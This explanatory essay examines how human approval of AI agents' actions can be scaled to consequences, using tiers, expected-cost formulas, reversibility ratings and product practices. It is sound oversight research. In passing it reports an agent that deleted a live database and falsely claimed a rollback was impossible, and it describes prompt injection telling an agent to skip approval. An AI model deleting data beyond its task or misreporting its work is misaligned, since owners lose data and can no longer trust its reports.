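# Matching human oversight to the consequences of an AI agent's actions

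## What it means to scale oversight to consequences

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that read or change things outside it. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model picks a tool, receives the result and picks again until the task is complete. An agent's actions range from opening a file to moving money, so many governance proposals and commercial products tie the amount of human oversight to the *consequence* of the agent's next action, meaning how much it can change for people, property or systems. Consequence includes severity, reach and *reversibility*, which is whether someone can undo the effects, how quickly, and with how much effort or money.

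A small online shop uses an agent to handle customer mail. The agent summarises the mailbox for the owner, replies to a customer who asked about delivery times, and refunds another for a broken lamp. Then it misreads a request to clear out old accounts and starts deleting the customer database. A bad summary wastes a few minutes of the owner's time. She cannot unsend a wrong reply, but a second email will usually correct it. A mistaken refund costs her at most the price of the lamp. The deletion removes every customer's record at once, and permanently if nobody kept a backup.

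No single rule for all four actions serves the owner well. Suppose a day brings 300 messages to summarise, 80 to answer, 10 refunds and the one deletion, and the agent must ask before each. At thirty seconds apiece, the 391 requests would take her more than three hours. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that oversight can cost a firm enough to undermine the reason for having an agent, which is that it works alone. The three hours may not add much safety either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve, and the deletion would be only one of the owner's 391 prompts.

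If the agent never has to ask for approval, it can send email without delay, but it can also delete the database. The owner could instead watch the agent work and keep a stop button within reach, but a deletion can finish before she has read the line reporting it.

A little arithmetic shows why the stakes should decide where she spends her attention. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is wrong, $q$ the chance that a reviewer catches the error, $L$ the loss if nobody does, and $c$ the cost of the review. Asking first pays when $pqL > c$. Say that the agent errs once in a hundred actions, that the owner catches half of the errors and that thirty seconds of her time cost 25 cents. An approval then pays for itself only where a mistake would cost more than $50. Summaries and most replies fall below that line, some refunds lie above it, and the deletion is nowhere near it. (The figures are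 invented; a real shop would have to estimate its own.)

The catch rate $q$ is also unlikely to stay constant. If the many trivial requests lower it from one half to one tenth, reviewing a deletion that would cost $100,000 prevents an expected loss of $100 instead of $500. So requests about harmless actions can make the shop less safe as well as waste time.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the same difficulty: people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, which depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It adds that developers may relax approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. A good record lowers $p$, which works well for refunds because the agent issues them every day. For the $100,000 deletion, asking remains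 worthwhile unless $p$ falls below one in 200,000, and no shop's agent will delete enough databases to establish that.

### Agents, actions and the loop

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which requires a language model that directs its own processes and tool use. Neither mentions what the system can change, which is what an overseer most needs to know, though Anthropic's comes closer because it includes tools.

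An agent's *action space* is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. The shop's agent can delete the database only because someone gave it credentials that allow deletion. Without those credentials, the owner would have no deletion to approve. *Autonomy* is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's direction or approval. An *approval step* is a point where the agent waits for a person to accept, change or refuse a proposed action.

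A *human in the loop* must approve an action before it happens. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the operator has to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people supply the feedback that trains a system. A *human on the loop* watches and can step in. If nobody answers, an action with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead after a timeout, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) defines the term.

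People often use these terms for whole systems, and *Recursive Governance* reserves "human in the loop" for an agent whose every action needs explicit approval. Current software allows finer control. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the programs that surround a model and run its tools, and describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Scaling oversight to consequences depends on this control. With it, the shop's owner could be in the loop for deletions, on the loop for refunds, and not oversee the summaries at all.

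### Use, autonomy or consequence

Rules that vary oversight differ in what they base it on. A *use-based rule* sets duties by a system's intended field or purpose, such as hiring or credit. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way. An *autonomy-based rule* sets them by how independently the agent operates. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), for instance, proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level" that should never exceed the accountability an organisation is prepared to accept. A *consequence-based rule* sets them by the possible consequences of the agent's actions, usually by sorting actions into *consequence tiers*, classes of similarly consequential actions that receive the same oversight.

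A rule about hiring and credit would not cover the shop's agent, even though it has database credentials, because its job is to answer customer mail. A rule that gave the whole agent one autonomy level would require the same oversight for the summary and the deletion. A consequence-based rule would treat them differently, but someone must first judge each action's consequences and may get them wrong.

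### From signatures to software

Organisations scaled approval to consequences long before they had software agents. An employee may buy stationery without asking, but needs a manager's signature for a laptop and cannot lease a building. Banks commonly have one person enter a large transfer and another release it. Even a treasurer who has made no mistakes in thirty years needs a second person to release the transfer, because the requirement depends on the payment rather than the treasurer's record.

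Engineers faced this question when deciding how much of a task to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work of an automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the shop, opening the mail is acquisition, summarising it is analysis, deciding on a refund is selection and sending the money is execution. The owner could automate the reading completely and still send the money herself.

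Parasuraman and colleagues chose the degree of automation first by its effects on the people who work with the system, since automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. Their secondary criteria included the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Today's consequence tiers developed from the latter criterion. In the original model, a designer chose the degree of automation for each function before the system ran. A language-model agent chooses its own sequence of actions while it runs, and a designer cannot list every sequence in advance, so part of the decision about oversight has to wait until the agent proposes an action.

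*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, extends the criterion to such agents. In its example, a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Several parties could have prevented this, including the company running the assistant, which could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The paper proposes that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and that the user should have to authorise them first.

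They propose two other measures besides approval. The agent should be unable to take some actions at all, such as controlling weapons. For a wider range of actions, the user should get a ledger of what the agent has done, which slows the work far less than approval does. Actions that a person reviews only afterwards, in the ledger, should be easier to undo than actions that need approval.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that a user may lack the context to understand what an approval will set in motion, and that a user with many approvals to give will give each one quickly. An agent that is banned from an action but allowed to send email could also persuade a person by email to take that action. The white paper leaves open how to decide which actions need approval given an agent's measured reliability, and how to keep reviewers from approving requests without scrutiny. It relies on examples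 and earlier research and includes no trial of its own, so it gives good reasons for requiring approval before high-stakes actions but does not show how much harm this prevents.

Later proposals have kept the idea but weighted it differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of generative models to write, defend and attack software, uses five properties of an action to limit how far it can be automated. Consequence is one, but the paper ranks reversibility above the rest because an error that can be undone leaves only the work of undoing it. If the shop has last night's backup, it can recover from the deletion in an afternoon. Time is another of the five properties. When an action must be taken before a competent person could review it, people cannot approve each action individually, however high the stakes.

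### Why power and independence need separate measures

How dangerous an agent is depends on more than its autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They distinguish it from *efficacy*, an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute market transactions worth millions of dollars.

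As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel word it, the adviser that executes trades also does so autonomously, so the example changes both autonomy and efficacy. The advisers would be equally autonomous in reaching a decision if both worked through the night, chose their own data and settled on trades without consulting anyone. In the morning, one would have produced a list that a person may ignore, and the other would have spent the money. The same error in reasoning would be only a bad suggestion from the first adviser but a loss from the second. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems also separate the two properties. They give AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, the same intermediate autonomy as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but a much lower efficacy, because AlphaGo's moves change nothing outside the game.

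An agent can also have high efficacy but little autonomy. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) use "agency" to mean something close to efficacy. They describe one agent that updates official records or sends formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. Another scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, with read-only access to its outside sources. If oversight depended on autonomy alone, the heavier duties would apply to the agent that posts briefings rather than the one that changes official records.

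Autonomy still affects safety because it determines how many chances a person has to correct a mistake before it takes effect. Safin and Balta conclude that an agent with more autonomy should have less power to act, unless it is reliable enough to manage alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless, among other conditions, the system's efficacy is wholly contained.

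It is hard to keep the measures separate. *Recursive Governance* scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, yet its benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". A system in which a person confirms each trade doesn't fit that benchmark, though a bad trade that the person misses loses just as much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework has a milder form of the same problem, since it rates efficacy lower where an agent's effects pass through human intermediaries, and a person at an approval step is arguably one of those. Safin and Balta avoid the problem at least for reversibility, which they treat as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. If a reviewer's presence lowers the rating of an action's consequences, the action will seem to need less review. It therefore makes sense to assess consequences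 in general by first asking what the action would do if it went ahead, and only then deciding who has to agree to it.

Efficacy also depends on where an agent works and which tools it has, so the same model can be harmless in one product and powerful in another. If the shop's agent began as a summariser and the owner then connected it to the payment system, its efficacy rose even though the model hadn't changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that safety rules should reflect such differences, because otherwise they will burden low-impact systems and under-protect people from high-impact ones. However, their profiles describe whole agents. If the owner rated her agent as a whole, its power to delete the database would determine the rating, and she would again have to approve its summaries. To avoid that, she has to rate each action separately.

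## How an action's consequences are rated

To rate each action separately, the shop's owner first has to decide which factors to consider. Published schemes use much the same ones. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists what makes an agent's failure worse: a field with little tolerance for error, access to sensitive data or outside systems, the ability to change things rather than only read them, and changes that are hard to reverse. It lists separately what makes a failure more likely, such as autonomy or a complicated task. Keeping the lists separate is sensible because deleting a database does the same damage whether or not the agent is usually careful.

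Some researchers give more weight to effects on other people. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) classifies a web action as high-risk if it has significant or irreversible consequences that may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of the effects of phone actions. The researchers added effects on other users after workshops with 12 specialists, partly because someone who receives sensitive information cannot unsee it.

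The owner can establish some of this when she connects a tool. The rest depends on the particular call, which is a single use of the tool by the agent with specific arguments, such as an amount and a recipient.

| Factor | Known from the tool | Known only from the call or its context |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Whether it can change anything | Which record changes and what depends on it |
| People affected | Whether it takes one target or a list | How many people are on the list |
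| Third parties | Whether it reaches outside the firm | Who gets the message or the money |
| Reversibility | Whether it has an undo function | Whether the backup works or the parcel has left |
| Value at stake | Any built-in maximum | The amount |
| Sensitivity of data | Which databases it can open | Which fields it reads and who will see them |

To rate an action, the software may also need context that isn't in the call. An instruction to cancel order 1183 looks the same before and after the parcel leaves the warehouse, so the software has to look up the order before it can rate the cancellation.

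Reversibility is the hardest aspect to rate. Zhang and colleagues started with three grades of it and ended with five. A user may be able to undo an action at once, in several steps, or in several steps before a deadline, as when a messaging app allows two minutes to retract a message. The difficulty may also depend on the stage an order has reached, or the user may need outside help. They also ask what remains after the reversal. For example, a reverted change to a shared document stays in the editing history.

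A case in IMDA's framework shows that reversing an action may not reverse its consequences. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The lowest tier, which covers 60% of requests, includes password resets. Dayos considers these fully reversible, so its agent handles them without an engineer. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again but cannot take back what the impostor has read. The lowest tier also includes access requests, while the highest, which the agent may not handle, includes permission changes. Granting access usually means changing a permission, so a request's tier can depend on its wording.

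The owner also can't rely on the agent to tell her what is reversible. UT Austin's course slides *Authorization you build* describe how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. The opposite error, reporting a backup that didn't exist, would have been far more harmful.

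### Tools that read and tools that act

Whether a tool can change anything is the easiest factor to establish in advance. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model classed 50.6% as tools that only read data, 13.4% as aids to reasoning, such as calculators, and 36.0% as tools that act, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

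Developers download a different mix of tools from the one they publish. Stein found that tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The download figures cover about a fifth of the servers, the small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. They also count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, even if the agent only reads. And "acting" includes running code in a sealed-off test environment, which may have almost no consequences. So the trend shows that developers are giving agents more means to act, but it doesn't measure how often agents use them or how much is at stake.

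To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and gave it that occupation's score from a US survey, in which workers reported how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools scored in the middle band, alongside work such as administering computer systems. Finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the scores reflect whole occupations, not the specific actions a tool can take. Stein notes that medical tools, for example, may process images but not authorise prescriptions.

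General-purpose tools are even harder to rate in advance. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has one use, whereas an agent with a browser can read a price, buy the item or close the account. The owner can rate a refund tool when she installs it, but she or her software has to rate each click the agent makes in a browser. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads included the ability to act.

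### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a matrix to grade an agent's efficacy by its degree of causal impact and the type of environment it acts in.

| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

An agent with constrained impact has limited effects that are typically local and temporary. Intermediate impact means substantial and lasting change, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects directly, and nobody can simply reset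 the result.

Above the bottom row, the level is $E = r + c - 1$, where $r = 1, 2, 3$ numbers the rows from constrained to comprehensive and $c = 1, 2, 3$ numbers the columns from simulated to physical. One step towards greater control therefore raises the level as much as one step towards the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as heuristics for use before deployment. They say that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting, and suggest adding speed, scale or thresholds of reversibility. They also ask for analysis of each sector and for input from industry, safety researchers and governance bodies.

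Some ordinary office work fits none of the columns. Suppose the shop's agent pays a supplier $4,000 by bank transfer. The payment isn't simulated, because the shop cannot reset the bank. It isn't mediated, because nobody has to interpret or carry out the agent's decision, and it isn't physical, because the agent moves no tangible object. Deleting the customer database fits no column either, and neither does Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own example of an adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

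A rater who has to choose a column anyway could defend quite different answers. If the transfer has constrained impact, it could be anything from E.1 to E.3. If the deletion has intermediate impact, it could be anything from E.2 to E.4. (A rater who considers the database the agent's whole environment might even call the impact comprehensive.)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments because they differ in whether changes persist, whether someone can reverse them, and how they affect others. In all three respects, a live bank account is much closer to a warehouse than to a simulation. The last column could therefore cover any direct effect on the world, whether through objects or records. The transfer would then be E.3 and the deletion E.4, which seems about right.

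Even with that fix, the matrix rates the agent as a whole, so its transfers of $40 and $40,000 get the same level. The matrix also gives E.0 to any agent that only reads data, even one that reads medical files, whereas IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a separate factor. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) uses even coarser ratings, listing customer service agents as "moderate risk" whether they issue refunds or only answer questions.

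### How well models and people rate actions

If software has to rate individual calls, a language model is the natural choice. Zheng and colleagues collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites and used 2,957 of them to test how well models do this. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site, looking for every action that would change something and labelling it. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and three reviewers then checked the labels. Typing a review without submitting it is rated safe. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk because the effect is minor, reversible and confined to the user. Posting the review or sending an email is high-risk.

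Without special training, the models did poorly. OpenAI's o3 identified between 26% and 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the test set and on whether it received a screenshot or a text version of the page. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, identified 80% of them on one test set, but only 22% of the low-risk actions there. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model on the remaining 1,982 actions, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it identified from 20% to 76%. On kinds of website that were not in its training data, it identified 67% of high-risk actions and rated the rest as less risky. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% identification rate too low where money or legal commitments are involved.

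The models also raised false alarms. Some labelled a step in the middle of a passport application as high-risk, although nothing happens until the applicant presses "Submit". Others gave the same label to a "Checkout" button that did not yet place an order. In the shop, mistakes like these would bring back the trivial requests that make the owner less attentive.

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about phones. Fifteen participants recorded 250 sequences of actions in everyday apps, choosing ones they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Sixteen annotators excluded incomplete recordings and rated the remaining 209, with at least two people assigned to each. They rated an action's impact as minimal if they would let an agent do it without asking them, moderate if they would want to confirm it, and significant if they would insist on doing it themselves.

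The best model, a version of GPT-4 that received screenshots, the taxonomy and worked examples with reasoning, chose the same level as the annotators 58% of the time. Always answering "moderate" would have matched the annotators on 49% of the actions, only nine percentage points less. Like the models in *WebGuard*, GPT-4 often overrated harmless actions. For example, it rated clearing a calculator's already empty history as having significant impact.

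Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The results for people are harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues report that the first two annotators agreed about reversibility only 55.5% of the time, even though the annotators were trained and had the screens in front of them. Reversibility is the property that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks first.

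Yet the annotators agreed on the overall level of impact 95.0% of the time. Perhaps they took the question about the overall level to be about how much control a person would want, and people can want the same amount of control for different reasons. The 95% figure also calls for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues say elsewhere that annotators who agreed on the categories could still differ over whether an impact was moderate or significant. Ratings based on comfort may therefore be consistent without reflecting what the action does, while ratings based on reversibility address the right thing but are less consistent. The owner would probably do better to ask a narrower question with a checkable answer, such as whether anyone has successfully restored last night's backup.

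### Small actions that add up

Even if every action is rated correctly, the ratings can understate the combined consequences of many actions. If refunds under $50 fall in the lowest tier, the shop's agent can issue 5,000 refunds of $40 without asking, and the shop could lose $200,000.

How dangerous this is depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If each refund independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the shop should expect about 50 bad refunds, costing $2,000, with a standard deviation of only about $280. If instead there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the refund policy and will get every refund wrong, the expected loss is still $2,000, but the shop could lose the whole $200,000. Rating each refund separately gives the same tier in both cases.

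Agents are prone to repeated mistakes because one misunderstanding can affect everything they do afterwards. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little in later steps. Stein adds that many agents run on the same underlying model, so a fault in that model can affect every agent built on it.

A cumulative limit, which payment law also uses, can reduce the loss from many small actions. If the owner allows 50 small refunds a day, a runaway agent stops after $2,000 instead of $200,000. But an agent that makes the same mistake 50 times a day will still issue all 5,000 refunds in 100 days if nobody notices, and ten agents with separate counters will do so in ten days. The owner therefore needs one counter for all her agents, and probably a monthly limit as well as a daily one. Even then, if she has to recall a faulty lamp, the limit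 will block legitimate refunds when customers most need them.

A limit also works only if there is something to count. For example, a stranger might write to the shop, claiming to be a customer, and ask for a new email address on the account. The agent makes the change, which takes seconds to reverse. The next day the stranger asks for a password reset, and the agent sends the link to the new address. Both steps are routine, but together they give the stranger control of the account. A limit on money would not be triggered, and a limit on address changes is unlikely to be triggered by a single change.

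*WebGuard*'s labelling also has trouble with such cases. Its annotators treat the earlier steps of a passport application as harmless and put the risk on the final click. This works when a process has a step that completes it, but neither of the stranger's requests looks like such a step. The order of actions matters too. The shop can recover deleted old records while it keeps its backups for 30 days. If the agent has already shortened that period to one day to save storage, the same deletion may be permanent by the time anyone notices a record is missing.

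A person who reads the agent's whole plan before it starts could spot the shortened backup period next to the deletion. IMDA suggests that reviewers should be able to edit such a plan as well as accept or refuse it. But a plan written in advance is often vague about the details that determine its consequences. UT Austin's slides give the example of "fix grades and notify everyone", where the agent discovers whose grades, which values and which recipients only as it works. A reviewer who approves that instruction is approving a goal that the agent can pursue in ways the reviewer never considered. A specific plan may go out of date when the agent meets something unexpected and changes course.

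Reviewing plans doesn't solve the refund problem either. The 5,000 refunds come from 5,000 conversations, each with a short, reasonable plan. The stranger's two requests may also arrive in separate conversations, perhaps with different agents, so no single plan contains both. The shop could address this second problem by taking recent activity on the same account into account when it rates each action. For example, it could treat a password reset as high-consequence for a week after a change of address. But such a rule catches only the combinations that somebody has thought of.

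### Six actions, two raters

The owner now asks two careful people to rate six of her agent's actions. She uses her own three tiers because *WebGuard*'s labels would put an email about delivery times in the same class as deleting the database. An action is low if the shop can fix a mistake within minutes for less than $50. It is medium if a mistake costs more or leaves a customer worse off for a while, and high if the harm could be large or lasting.

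| Action | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer when a parcel will arrive | Low: a second email corrects it | Low, for the same reason |
| Look up an address and past orders | Low: nothing changes | Medium: the person asking may not be the customer |
| Refund $40 for a broken lamp | Low: it costs less than $50 | Medium: the agent may be making the same mistake with everyone |
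| Cancel an order | Low: the shop can enter it again | Medium: the parcel may have left, or the last lamp may sell |
| Change the email address on an account | Low: it takes seconds to change back | High: the new address can receive a password reset |
| Delete all accounts unused for two years | High: it affects hundreds of customers | High: nobody has tested the backup |

The two raters agree on the mildest and most drastic actions but differ on the four in between. The first rater judges each action as described, while the second judges what could reasonably follow from it. Both approaches are defensible, but if each rater handled half of the shop's tools, similar actions would get different oversight for no good reason.

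Better information would settle some of the disagreement between the raters. The software can check whether the parcel has left and how many lamps are in stock, and with those facts both raters would probably give a particular cancellation the same tier. It can also check whether the customer confirmed the change of address from the old address. If so, the second rater has much less reason to worry.

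Even with all the facts, the raters could still disagree about the lookup and the refund. The owner has to decide whether reading personal data counts as a consequence, and whether she is rating one refund or a month of them. She might rate a lookup as low when the request comes from the address on the account, and as medium otherwise. She could rate each refund as low and set a separate limit on the daily total, which would address the second rater's worry without sending the owner a question about every refund for a broken lamp.

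## When the agent must stop and ask

The two raters can tell the shop's owner how bad each action might be. Whether the agent should interrupt her also depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how likely she is to notice, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

### What a question is worth

The earlier rule, $pqL > c$, comes from comparing what the shop can expect to lose with and without a question. With $d$ now standing for the owner's catch rate $q$, asking lowers the expected loss from $pL$ to $p(1-d)L$ but adds its own cost, $c$. It is the better choice when

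$$p(1-d)L + c < pL,$$

which simplifies to $p \times L \times d > c$.

Suppose the agent's owner catches 60% of errors when asked, and each question costs her $1 in time and delay. If 1% of the agent's emails are wrong and a wrong email costs $50, asking saves 0.01 × $50 × 0.6 = $0.30 on average, so the agent should send the email without asking. If only 0.1% of its deletions from the live ("production") database are wrong but a wrong one costs $200,000, asking saves 0.001 × $200,000 × 0.6 = $120 on average, so the agent should ask, even though it makes errors a tenth as often with deletions as with emails.

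Even with her approval, the deletion carries an expected loss of $80, because she misses 40% of errors. The agent should leave the old accounts alone, whether or not she would say yes, unless clearing them out is worth more than $81 to the shop. Some actions therefore belong on a list of things the agent never does.

The owner will also refuse some actions that were right. If she refuses a correct action with probability $r$, and each such refusal costs the shop $B$, asking pays only when

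$$p \times L \times d > c + (1-p) \times r \times B.$$

Wrongful refusals by the owner matter little for the deletion. If she wrongly refuses one in twenty, and each refusal means $100 of extra work, the cost of asking rises from $1 to about $6. They matter much more when the agent is trying to prevent harm. Suppose three customers report sparks from a lamp and the agent wants to take it off sale. The reports have a 10% chance of being mistaken, in which case withdrawing the lamp loses the shop $500 in sales, so asking saves $30. But if the owner wrongly refuses 5% of justified withdrawals, and each refusal leads to $2,000 in returns and damage, asking costs $90 on average. The agent should withdraw the lamp and tell her afterwards.

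If nobody answers the agent's question, the effect can be the same as a refusal. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, advises customers to set a time limit on each request, after which it goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is safe for the deletion but dangerous for the lamp.

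### From scheduling meetings to deleting databases

Engineers were weighing asking against acting in this way long before language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

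Horvitz starts with two choices, acting and not acting, and two possibilities, that the user wants the service or doesn't. Each of the four outcomes gets a utility between zero and one. Let $g$ be how much better it is to act than not to act when she wants the service, and $h$ how much worse when she doesn't. The expected utilities are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{h}{g + h},$$

and the software should act when the probability that she wants the service exceeds $p^*$. Horvitz then adds asking as a third choice. It is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less convenient than a wanted one, which produces two thresholds instead of one.

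In an invented example, acting scores 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if she doesn't. Not acting scores 0.4 if she wants it and 0.8 if she doesn't, and asking scores 0.9 and 0.7. If LookOut can't ask, it should act when the probability that she wants the service is above 57%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 17%, ask between 17% and 87.5%, and act above that. If an unwanted action is much worse, the upper threshold rises towards 100%, so LookOut should ask across a wider range of probabilities.

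The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when she is concentrating on something else, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message because people need time to read. For the shop, this suggests that $c$ isn't fixed. Ten questions asked together at the end of the day may disrupt the owner less than ten separate interruptions, if none of the actions is urgent.

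The approval rule needs $d$, which Horvitz's calculation doesn't include, because the shop's owner has to find a mistake in somebody else's work and may fail. LookOut's user already knew whether she wanted a meeting, so her answer was enough to decide what to do.

Horvitz also lets designers and users set thresholds directly, without estimating utilities, but he notes that such a threshold still implies assumptions about them. If the owner tells the agent to ask before every email, she is acting as though a wrong email costs at least $167, given the other figures above. Once she sees that figure, she may think it is too high.

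### When the estimates are uncertain

Nobody knows $p$ or $L$ exactly, but this hardly matters for the deletion. Even if either estimate were a hundred times too high, asking would still save $1.20 at a cost of $1.

The email is harder because rare disasters can make up most of the average loss. Suppose that most wrong emails cost $50, but a few send customers' details to a stranger and cost $100,000. If one wrong email in 1,000 does this, the average loss is about $150 and asking saves $0.90, so the agent should still send without asking. If one in 500 does, the average loss is about $250 and asking saves $1.50, so the agent should ask. At 80 replies a day, the shop sends fewer than 300 wrong emails a year, so the owner could wait a decade without learning which rate is right. She would do better to split the category, so that the agent asks only when an email contains personal data or goes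 to someone who hasn't written to the shop before.

Averages are also misleading when the agent's error rate is higher on actions where mistakes cost more. Suppose that 99 of every 100 files it deletes are temporary copies, and 1 in 1,000 of those deletions is a mistake that costs $1. The other file is an original, and 1 in 50 of those deletions is a mistake that costs $20,000. Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss gives a saving from asking of 14 cents a file. The true average saving is $2.40, nearly all of it from the originals.

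Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which covers the approval software in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent does something dangerous. One is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. An agent that makes this mistake will also underestimate the need to ask, so the system that stores the resource, not the agent, should label it as a test copy.

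### Lists, tiers and limits

Products rarely calculate any of this. They use simpler rules that stand in for the calculation, and each kind leaves something out.

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The type of action or command | Run, ask or refuse | The same command can have different effects |
| Three tiers | Rated impact and reversibility | Act, act and notify, or wait for approval | Someone has to place every action, and a notice comes too late for permanent harm |
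| Money threshold | An amount | Act below it, ask above it | Split payments, and losses unrelated to the price |
| Judging model | The request, the proposed action and sometimes its effects | Allow, block or ask | Vague consent and hidden effects |
| Good record | Past approvals and errors | Fewer questions | Rare errors don't show up in a short record |

OpenAI had Operator, an early browsing agent, ask for confirmation before critical actions, partly because some mistakes are hard to reverse (*Operator System Card*). It trained Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, to ask before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). In tests published in July 2025, ChatGPT agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about the same as two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate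 because many of the failures were wrongly counted. The rates for critical actions were higher, at 100% for financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages or report how often the agent asks unnecessarily.

These rates add another factor to the formula. If the agent asks with probability $a$ when it should, the saving from the rule is $p \times a \times d \times L$ before costs. An $a$ of 0.91 would reduce the saving by only 9% if the missed questions were random, but they may not be. The model that decides whether to ask may itself have misunderstood the task, so it could skip the question in the cases where its action is wrong. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page (a *prompt injection*) can also tell it not to ask. A recall rate measured on ordinary tasks doesn't account for either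 problem.

OpenAI adds two controls for places and actions where it doesn't want to rely on confirmations alone. When the agent works in a sensitive place such as an email or bank account, "Watch Mode" pauses it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. The user therefore has to keep watching, which takes much more effort than answering one question. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some high-stakes financial tasks, including transfers between accounts. In tests it refused 89.0% of them, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. A user might still catch an attempted transfer at the confirmation step, if the agent treats it as a transaction and asks.

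*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records approval requirements for each product. It lists Claude Code as needing permission to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files and read outside the starting folder. But it rates Claude Code's autonomy as ranging from level 1 to level 4, because in one mode it resembles a simple chatbot and in another it carries out many steps without approval. Counting the products that have approval steps would therefore reveal little about how often anyone has to approve anything. According to the Index, ChatGPT Agent has to involve the user in tasks such as checking out a shopping cart, but in some cases it can ask for feedback, receive none and carry on, which is the opposite of the blocking default that AWS recommends.

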